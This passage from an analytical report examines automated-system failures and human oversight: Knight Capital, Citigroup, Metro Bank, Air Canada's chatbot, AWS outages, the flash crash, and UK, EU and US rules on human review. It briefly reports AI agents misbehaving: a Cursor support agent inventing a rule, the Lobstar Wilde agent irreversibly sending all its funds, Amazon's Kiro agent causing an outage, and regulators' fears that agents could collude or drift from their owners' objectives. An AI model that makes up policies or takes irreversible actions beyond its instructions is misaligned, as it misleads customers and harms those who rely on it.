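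At that speed, Knight's staff were on the loop at best. They did have an early warning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they came in. That habit may have been sensible if most such messages were harmless.

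When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so they had to know it already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no connection to anything that could stop the router. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

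The technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers on which it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since it had gone live that morning. But Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so even a five-minute discussion was expensive, and it had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system first and look for the cause afterwards.

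Knight also had a compliance department, which had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the episode. It fined Knight $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had already cost.

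### Warnings ignored

A trader at Citigroup's London desk made a mistake in 2022 that automated controls only partly stopped. On 2 May, a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

The trader did check the total, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

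A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. At two seconds each, reading them all would have taken 24 minutes. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup, the trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The most useful warning was about the order's total size, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found. A second pop-up showed the correct total, about $196 billion after the first blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

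This resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but only a record of the trader's earlier pop-ups could show whether habit was to blame. Even if it wasn't, the trader could dismiss all 711 warnings with a single button, which made the list a poor test of attention.

The automated controls did better than the people at this stage. "Hard" limits, which traders can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order. Another $7 billion failed to enter the trading algorithm, and further controls suspended $163 billion after trading began. Together they halted 94 per cent of the order by value, but the remaining 6 per cent was about 450 times what the trader had meant to sell. Fortunately for Citigroup, the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day and had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later.

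Two teams could have stopped it sooner. The desk that normally monitored such trades was on scheduled leave and had handed over its duties at 08:48, eight minutes before the mistake, to a team that mainly monitored clients' orders. That team's system received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, and the team escalated none of them. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking newswires to find out why European shares were falling, and did not at first connect the fall with their own bank.

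The second team's software filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts. The team emailed the first team at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 on a different screen, which should have shown a positive position of $1.075 billion from the desk's exposure to a client's trade. Instead it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took another three minutes and several attempts. Unlike the monitoring teams, the trader knew what the number should be. Bainbridge argued that a monitor needs something to compare a machine's output with, and that applies here even though the machine was carrying out a person's instruction.

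Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). A fairly ordinary control could have prevented the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on the total value of such an order in 2013, but the bank never extended it to London.

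### Silence mistaken for safety

When anti-money-laundering software raises no alert about a customer, the customer may be innocent, or the software may never have received the transactions. An investigator who sees only alerts can't tell which is true.

Metro Bank, a British high street bank, introduced automated monitoring on 6 June 2016. The software accepted a transaction only if it already had a record of the account. But if a customer opened an account and used it the same day, a coding error left the account record out of the data feed. The software then rejected that day's transactions and all later ones until the record was updated.

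The error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions, worth £31.5 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro. The average was 280 transactions per account, so the software was missing far more than those from a customer's first day. Other data problems brought the total missed to over 60 million, about 6 per cent of all transactions the bank handled between June 2016 and December 2020.

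The error was there from the software's first day, so Metro's staff could not have noticed a sudden drop in alerts. The rejected records went into folders, but the bank had no regular process for reviewing the transactions in them. The folders also contained internal transactions that didn't need monitoring, which hid how many others did.

Some junior employees realised that the rejected data was a serious problem, investigated it, and tried to alert senior staff in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018, the committee responsible for financial crime agreed to review the issue. It then removed this decision from the final minutes, intending to return to the issue once it understood it better. The committee didn't discuss it again until April 2019, when the bank came across the coding error while testing an upgrade to another system.

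Metro fixed the error that July, but did not introduce a daily comparison between the number of records it sent to the software and the number that arrived until December 2020. This check requires no knowledge of money laundering. If the bank sends a million records and the software accepts 940,000, somebody needs to find out what happened to the other 60,000.

The bank later reviewed many of the 60 million transactions, finishing in 2022. As a result, it submitted 153 reports of suspicious activity and told 43 customers that it was closing their accounts. It had already submitted 1,403 reports about customers covered by the review, so only about a tenth of the reports came from the late check. The gap may therefore have hidden less crime than its size suggests, although a report that arrives several years late is much less useful to the police.

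*Metro Bank*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Hickman & Rose, notes that the FCA had also criticised the automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within three years, and that faulty data feeds seem to recur.

### Noticed, but not put right

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

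Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a partial refund the day before flying home. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

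Air Canada's software gave the wrong advice, and people at the airline then decided not to compensate the customer for it. The employee who handled the complaint by email may have lacked the authority to make an exception. The correspondence led only to an offer of a C$200 coupon.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

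The sum is tiny beside the other losses, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 200 other passengers had each lost as much and given up, together they would have lost about C$130,000. The case is weaker evidence about modern AI, because Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using. It could have been picking from prewritten answers.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

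The SEC published its findings on Knight 14 months after the event, and the FCA published its findings on Citigroup after two years. Companies have adopted AI agents only recently, so the evidence on the agents' failures still comes mostly from press reports and the companies themselves.

In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, a company that sells programming software, told customers they were limited to one device, a rule the agent had invented. One of Cursor's founders confirmed the mistake, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which does not give the cost. Cursor customers would have found no written policy to check the answer against, as Moffatt could, and might have concluded that the rule was new.

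In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde misinterpreted a social media user's request for a small donation and sent the user its entire cryptocurrency holdings. Nobody could reverse the transfer. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created the agent and given it control of the funds. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of incidents, values the holdings at $441,000, though accounts of the amount differ.

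Lobstar Wilde was one person's agent and not a bank's, so its mistake is weak evidence of how banks control theirs. But the mistake resembles one that a customer service agent could make with refunds. The shop that refunded the cracked lamp would have lost at most £50 on a single request, because its payment system had a limit. Lobstar Wilde could apparently send everything at once, and no bank can recall a cryptocurrency transfer, so a person who noticed a second later would have been too late to stop it.

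### Wrong delivery times at Amazon

Good official findings on automated decisions are harder to find in logistics than in banking, perhaps because a wrong delivery date usually leads to a complaint rather than an inquiry. The closest recent case concerns the delivery times Amazon promises its customers, and the evidence is weaker than for the banks.

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's website gave customers incorrect delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A separate failure on 5 March reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. It lasted six hours and was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to Fortune (2026). A lost order is not necessarily a lost sale, since the customer may buy the item later.

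AI's role in this is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back several months, but the reference later disappeared. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools. In its account, quoted in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. It is unclear whether this was the incident with the delivery times.

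If Amazon is right, the agent provided decision support and the engineer was a human in the loop. The engineer could reject the advice but presumably had no reason to suspect that the wiki was out of date. A link to the source and the date of its last update might have been more useful than a second approval. Amazon chose to add human review, and for 90 days engineers working on critical systems needed extra approvals and had to document their changes more fully. Their changes also had to pass automated reliability checks, so if outages become rarer, it will be hard to tell which measure helped.

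An earlier incident in Amazon's cloud business led to a similar disagreement. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, cites a Financial Times report that in December 2025 an engineer let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, try to fix a problem by itself, and that the agent caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for analysing customers' costs. Amazon blamed a badly configured access permission and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a manual change. Both explanations could be correct, since the agent may have taken the harmful step and the permission may have allowed it to.

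### Would more people have helped?

None of these cases is good evidence that staff cuts cause failures. The breaches that the SEC and the FCA listed at Knight, Citigroup and Metro concerned missing limits, badly designed alerts and weak procedures, not a shortage of employees. Citigroup's usual monitoring desk was empty that morning because of leave, but another team was covering for it and had the alerts. At Metro, employees found the problem, but managers did nothing about it. An extra person at Knight would have helped if they had checked the eighth server, but someone watching the monitoring screen couldn't have stopped the router from there.

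The cases also can't show how often automated systems fail. Regulators investigate large losses and serious breaches, so their findings leave out mistakes that a reviewer quickly corrected and wrongly refused loans that nobody discovered. To calculate a failure rate, one would need to know how many decisions similar systems made without trouble. Metro's 6 per cent is a rate, but it measures unmonitored transactions, most of which were presumably innocent.

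Processes run by people fail too. At Citigroup, a person entered a correct number in the wrong field, and at Knight, someone forgot to update a server. A fair comparison would give the same cases to people and to software and count the errors of both. The experiments in the previous section come closest, and in two of them the AI did better than people working alone. But they measured errors in individual cases, so they cannot show how likely a system is to repeat one error four million times.

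A rare failure that repeats one error many times can matter more than the ordinary error rate. Suppose a firm's employees make 1,200 mistakes a year that cost $2,000 each, or $2.4 million. Software that replaces them makes only 120 such mistakes a year, which cost $240,000, but each year it also has a one in 20 chance of a failure that costs $100 million. Such failures add an average of $5 million a year, so the software's errors cost more than twice as much on average as the employees' did. The firm might not find this out for a long time, because it has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without such a failure.

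## Can a failure spread beyond one firm, and can people take the work back?

Knight and Citigroup bore most of the losses from their own trading mistakes, but some failures reach many firms at once. This can happen when firms depend on the same supplier, or when their systems react in the same way to the same signal. One firm's software can also pass a wrong answer to another's.

### One error, ten firms

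Suppose ten freight brokers use software to take orders, and each broker's software fails on one day in 100. A broker whose software fails needs 50 temporary clerks to do the work by hand, and the local agency has 60. If the failures are independent, two or more brokers' software will fail on the same day about 0.4 per cent of the time, or three days in two years. Usually only two brokers are affected on those days, and the agency is 40 clerks short.

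Now suppose all ten brokers buy from one supplier, whose software also fails on one day in 100. Each broker's software fails as often as before, but all ten brokers need clerks on the same day, so the agency is 440 clerks short.

A big supplier may be more reliable than ten small ones. If its software failed on only one day in 500, the agency would run out of clerks less often, but the shortage would be 11 times as large. If all ten brokers compared only failure rates, they would all choose the big supplier.

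Errors that pass from firm to firm are harder to spot. Suppose a phone company wrongly reports that the plumber missed three payments. A credit reference agency adds this to his file, and five lenders use models that take the file into account and refuse him credit. An underwriter at any of the five could see the missed payments in his file and uphold the refusal. All five refusals depend on the same wrong record, even though they look like separate assessments.

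Firms that use different AI models can still fail together. The Bank of England and the FCA run a group of outside experts called the AI Consortium, which discussed this risk in February. Members thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause linked failures within and between firms even where the models differ (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). For example, the ten brokers could use ten different models and still all stop at once if those models ran in the same data centre and it failed.

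### The database with no address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage of this kind in October 2025. In Britain, it disrupted services at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

AWS attributes the outage to software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, one of its databases. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses for its data centres in Virginia. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other was clearing out old lists and deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB then had no address in the region, so programs that tried to connect couldn't find it.

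The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand, and they finished more than two and a half hours after the outage began. By then another system, which manages AWS's servers, had fallen too far behind to catch up. The engineers had no established procedure for recovering it, and customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon.

People were essential to the repair, but they worked for AWS, so even excellent reviewers of a bank's automated decisions could only have waited.

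### How many firms share a supplier?

In the Bank of England and FCA's October 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 per cent of the highly material ones. The largest suppliers' shares, which Lewis Silkin also gives, have risen since the 2024 survey that Lewis Silkin (2024) summarised.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI from outside suppliers | About 33% | 39% |
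| Three largest cloud suppliers | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model suppliers | 44% | 54% |

The increases are approximate because the respondents and questions changed between the surveys. The 54 per cent is a share of reported relationships between firms and suppliers, so it doesn't show how many firms depend on the three largest suppliers.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee their own systems, but only 24 per cent did so for outside ones. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts for highly material outside systems. If ten banks accept the same supplier's word that it has tested a model, all ten are relying on a single check. A contract may get a bank compensation after a failure, but it won't restore customers'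 payments on the day.

Suppliers can also change a system after a bank has approved it. Consortium members complained in February that firms have limited control over updates, which often come at short notice. If an update on Tuesday night caused a model to read "payment pending" as "payment failed", every bank using the model could be chasing customers by Wednesday morning for money they had already sent.

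Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested an exit plan for moving the work elsewhere. Even a tested plan might be little use in an outage like Amazon's, because moving a bank's systems can take months. An exit plan would help more if a supplier went bankrupt or doubled its prices.

### When programs react alike

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, a large fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

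High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program's target is to sell 900. If traders double the volume just by reselling to one another, the target rises to 1,800, although there are no new buyers.

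As prices fell, many other firms' systems paused trading. Each pause was sensible, because a sudden fall can mean the price data are wrong. But so many buyers withdrew together that some shares traded for a cent. A five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

The cause of the crash is disputed. The exchange where the fund was selling objected that the fund's sales made up only 1.3 per cent of that day's trading in the contracts. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them), and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Whatever started it, the buyers' programs made it worse by following reasonable rules at the same time.

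### Breeden and Hall on AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, fears that AI agents could do something similar. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June, Breeden (2026) argued that agents could make markets more volatile in a crisis if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from the ones their owners gave them. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly.

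The Bank is experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to *herding*, in which many traders buy or sell together. One project, Logos, observes agents built on language models in a simulated market. Breeden gave no results. A useful test would run the same market twice, once with every agent on the same model and once with a mixture of models, to see whether prices fall less with the mixture.

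The experiments could also explore whether an agent's objectives should include the public interest, or whether markets need something like a kill switch. For example, an agent could lose points for selling into a falling market. But a firm whose agent held back would lose money to a firm whose agent sold first, so few firms would adopt such a penalty voluntarily.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, put more emphasis on what is familiar about agents. In a speech published in November 2026, he described a "new age of delegation" but pointed out that delegation is old, and so is the risk that whoever acts for you will pursue something you don't want. Banks already have this problem with traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks. According to Legal 500, Hall called for governance, transparency and accountability but not for new regulations.

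Even so, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This was a stronger warning than he gave in October 2025, when he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

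Hall's comparison with human delegation works well for an agent that disobeys its owner, but less well for herding, where every agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. In 2010, the firms whose programs stopped buying had no reason to discipline anybody. Better governance inside each firm might not have revealed the problem, which arose only from the programs' combined behavior.

Human traders also herd and panic without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries' bond markets. The Bank's contacts suggested that funds reducing their borrowing had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. AI agents might make such episodes faster or more frequent.

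Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly worries that even legitimate AI agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Suppose a bank holds £5 billion of deposits and can pay out £1 billion at once. If agents manage 30 per cent of the deposits and all try to move the money on the same rumour, they will request £1.5 billion within minutes. Customers withdrawing it themselves might take a week, giving the bank time to raise cash or disprove the rumour.

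### Is the Bank waiting to see?

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence*). It accused them of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to "potential serious harm" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and it wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let financial regulators oversee their services to the sector.

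The Bank denied the charge. In a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) listed the Bank's surveys, roundtables, expert groups and guidance. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank was also analysing AI scenarios and working to include them in cyber and operational tests.

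Much of that list is monitoring, which largely means waiting for problems to appear. The simulations go further because they are meant to find a problem before it occurs in a real market. The Bank planned to include AI scenarios in its broader stress tests rather than promise the separate AI test the committee requested. This could work equally well if the scenarios are severe enough.

The committee's other request was partly met on 10 July, when AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle were designated critical third parties, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The four include major cloud providers but not the specialist AI developers whose models banks use. Designation also doesn't prevent outages. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google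 as a reason not to depend on a single provider.

Breeden's position may also have moved. In June she said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. She said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", so any shift is small so far.

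### Back to pen and paper

When a system stops, a firm may be able to do some of the work by hand, although no bank could process card payments that way. C.H. Robinson's agent for entering emailed truckload orders saved 600 hours a day, so replacing it would take about 75 people working eight hours each. The company has more than 11,000 employees and could probably move 75 of them from other work for a day or two.

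Cyberattacks in 2025 forced several large companies to try doing automated work by hand. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, kept its shops open after an attack that April but stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Manual processes in its food business led to extra waste and logistics costs, and the company expected the attack to reduce its annual profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Its executives later told MPs that other firms should make sure they could run on pen and paper.

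United Natural Foods, an American distributor that supplies Whole Foods, shut down some of its systems in June 2025 and used workarounds to keep supplying customers. It estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. That is four to five days' worth for a company that sells about $32 billion of goods a year. Because the disruption lasted for weeks, the company seems to have kept much of its business going or recovered some of the lost orders afterwards. The Japanese brewer Asahi took orders by pen, paper and fax after an attack that September, but it could ship only part of its usual range.

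These were attacks on ordinary business systems, not AI failures, but they are still good evidence about manual fallback because staff faced the same task whatever had stopped the software. They also suggest that some work is much easier to take back than other work, since shop staff can sell a sandwich without the stock system but can't take an online order without a website.

Working by hand also creates a backlog. Suppose a depot normally handles 1,000 orders a day, but its staff can manage only 300 on paper. After a three-day outage, 2,100 orders are waiting. If the depot can then process 1,100 a day while new orders arrive at the usual rate, it needs three weeks to catch up, so it would do better to discard the old orders for perishable goods such as strawberries.

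Banks are even less able to fall back on paper. During a computer failure at Barclays on 31 January 2025, more than half of the online payments its customers attempted failed. Branch staff could help some customers get cash, but they couldn't send the payments without the computer that had failed.

Breeden's ideas for recovery therefore mostly involve other machines. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", meaning empty computers. One bank could also take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022. But a backup gives little protection if it runs on the same supplier's cloud as the main system. The rescuing bank also needs spare capacity, and if ten banks fail together, it may face the same problem as the agency with 60 clerks.

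### Skills that fade

A firm with enough staff can still find that they no longer know how to do the work. The best evidence comes from other occupations. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors had been using AI for only a few months. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too.

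Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last much better than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read its instruments. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

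If freight is similar, a planner who has relied on software for years could still phone a carrier and fill in a booking form, but she might struggle to decide which of 40 late shipments to deal with first, or to notice that a price is implausible. She needs those same skills to supervise the software, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm, which is the closest case to a bank's back office. The firm had used software for years to handle clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When it stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they had lost much of their understanding of the task. They had not noticed this while the software was producing the right numbers.

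A single case can't show how quickly bank or freight staff lose their skills, and good measurements for either group are hard to find. A broker could measure this itself by having five of its 40 planners work without the software for two hours each month and counting how many shipments they book correctly. Each planner would get a turn every eight months, which may be too seldom to keep anyone in practice, but the broker would at least know how many shipments it could handle in a day without the software.

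## What human involvement does the law require?

Most laws in Europe and the United States let software make decisions without a person approving each one. Where they do require human involvement, it is usually to reconsider a decision after the applicant, worker or customer objects. Lawmakers have paid less attention to whether staff could still do the work if the software stopped.

Several of these laws depend on whether a person's involvement is "meaningful", which is hard to judge from outside. Suppose a bank clerk approves 400 of the lending software's recommendations to accept or refuse applicants in six working hours. No recommendation takes effect until she approves it, so she is a human in the loop, but she has an average of 54 seconds for each case.

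The average time a reviewer spends on each case could be misleading. If she reviews 400 cases in six hours, she averages 54 seconds each, which sounds like a rubber stamp. But if 380 of them are easy acceptances that take her 20 seconds each, she has almost 12 minutes for each of the 20 refusals. To judge her work, a regulator would need to know how she divides her time, what she reads and whether she ever disagrees with the software.

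The main rules were at different stages in December 2026:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | In force since 2018 | Make significant decisions, or often reconsider them on request if an exception applies |
| UK data protection law (Articles 22A to 22D) | In force since February 2026 | Reconsider significant decisions on request |
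| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force since the 1970s | Nothing |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December | Decide whether to suspend or remove a worker |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | Nothing, but real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules |
| Spain's customer service law | Companies have until late December to adapt | Talk to customers who ask for a person |
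| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Delayed to December 2027 for credit and employment | Oversee the system |

### The borrower

The nurse who lost her kitchen loan because the software ignored her overtime would have different rights in Lyon, Leeds and Chicago.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software alone makes and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) lists three exceptions. A bank can let software refuse an applicant if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can contest the refusal, give their side and ask for a person to intervene.

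If the clerk approved the refusal, Article 22 may not apply, depending on what she did. In 2017, a group of EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a "token review". They expected the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who spends 12 minutes on the payslips and can overrule the software would probably pass this test. If she only reads the word "refuse" and clicks, she would fail it, and the bank would still need one of the three exceptions.

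In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. If the clerk refuses everyone whose score is below a cut-off, the agency has effectively made the decision and has to comply with Article 22. If she weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, the agency has a better argument that the bank made the decision.

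In February 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or a court rather than refuse to answer. The nurse would learn from a good explanation that the bank ignored her overtime and that she would have passed if it had been counted. This may help her more than a clerk's signature, because she would know what to contest. But she might have to request her data to learn that software had made the decision.

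The bank has more freedom in Leeds, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026. Firms can now let software alone make significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new system "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

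These safeguards could take much less staff time than the clerk does. If the software refuses 20 of the 400 applicants and two of those 20 object, reviewing each case for half an hour takes an hour a day, compared with the clerk's six. But the other 18 get no review, including any who were wrongly refused and didn't realise it.

Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the safeguards apply only if there is no meaningful human involvement. This gives a bank an awkward incentive to keep the clerk and call her work meaningful, even if she only clicks, because it must offer the nurse a human review if it admits that its software decides. Unless somebody checks the bank's claim, the nurse could be worse off than if there were no clerk.

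The ICO has been working on a clearer test. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The clerk meets the timing requirement, but her authority is doubtful if, for example, her manager questions every refusal she reverses. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

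British banks still had no final guidance late in 2026. The ICO published a draft in March and planned to finish it in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. A separate code of practice will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026).

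In Chicago, federal law entitles the nurse to reasons for a refusal but doesn't require a person to review her application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses her must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, usually within 30 days. This duty is the same whether a clerk read the file, clicked without reading it, or no clerk was involved. The reason could also be too brief to help, since "insufficient income" would be accurate but would leave out the overtime.

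### The worker

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine for automated decisions about workers. Uber's software had suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare. The regulator said the software had also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22 and the duty to tell people how a company uses their data.

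The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026). Drivers who lost their accounts lost their income from Uber at once, often without an explanation, and didn't know software had made the decision. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The company says the practices ended in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026).

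Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent removals. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek report, it considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 removed for low ratings across Europe in 2021. If that number is right, it weakens any argument that human review would have cost too much. The clerk would get through 126 cases in about two hours at her usual speed, and one person spending an hour on each driver could investigate them all in 21 working days. Temporary suspensions for suspected fraud may have been far more common, and Uber had more reason to impose those quickly.

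The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter than the GDPR for people who find work through apps such as Uber's. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and IO+ reported in August that they were still doing so. A driver's rights may therefore depend for a while on which country she works in.

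The directive doesn't set a minimum time for each decision, even if the clerk makes 400 a day. It does require the people who oversee the system to have the competence, training and authority to override it, and it protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. That protection matters for a reviewer who notices an error but is afraid to correct it.

Most of the directive does not apply to ordinary employees. The warehouse worker whose heavy boxes made her look slow would have to rely on the GDPR or national employment law.

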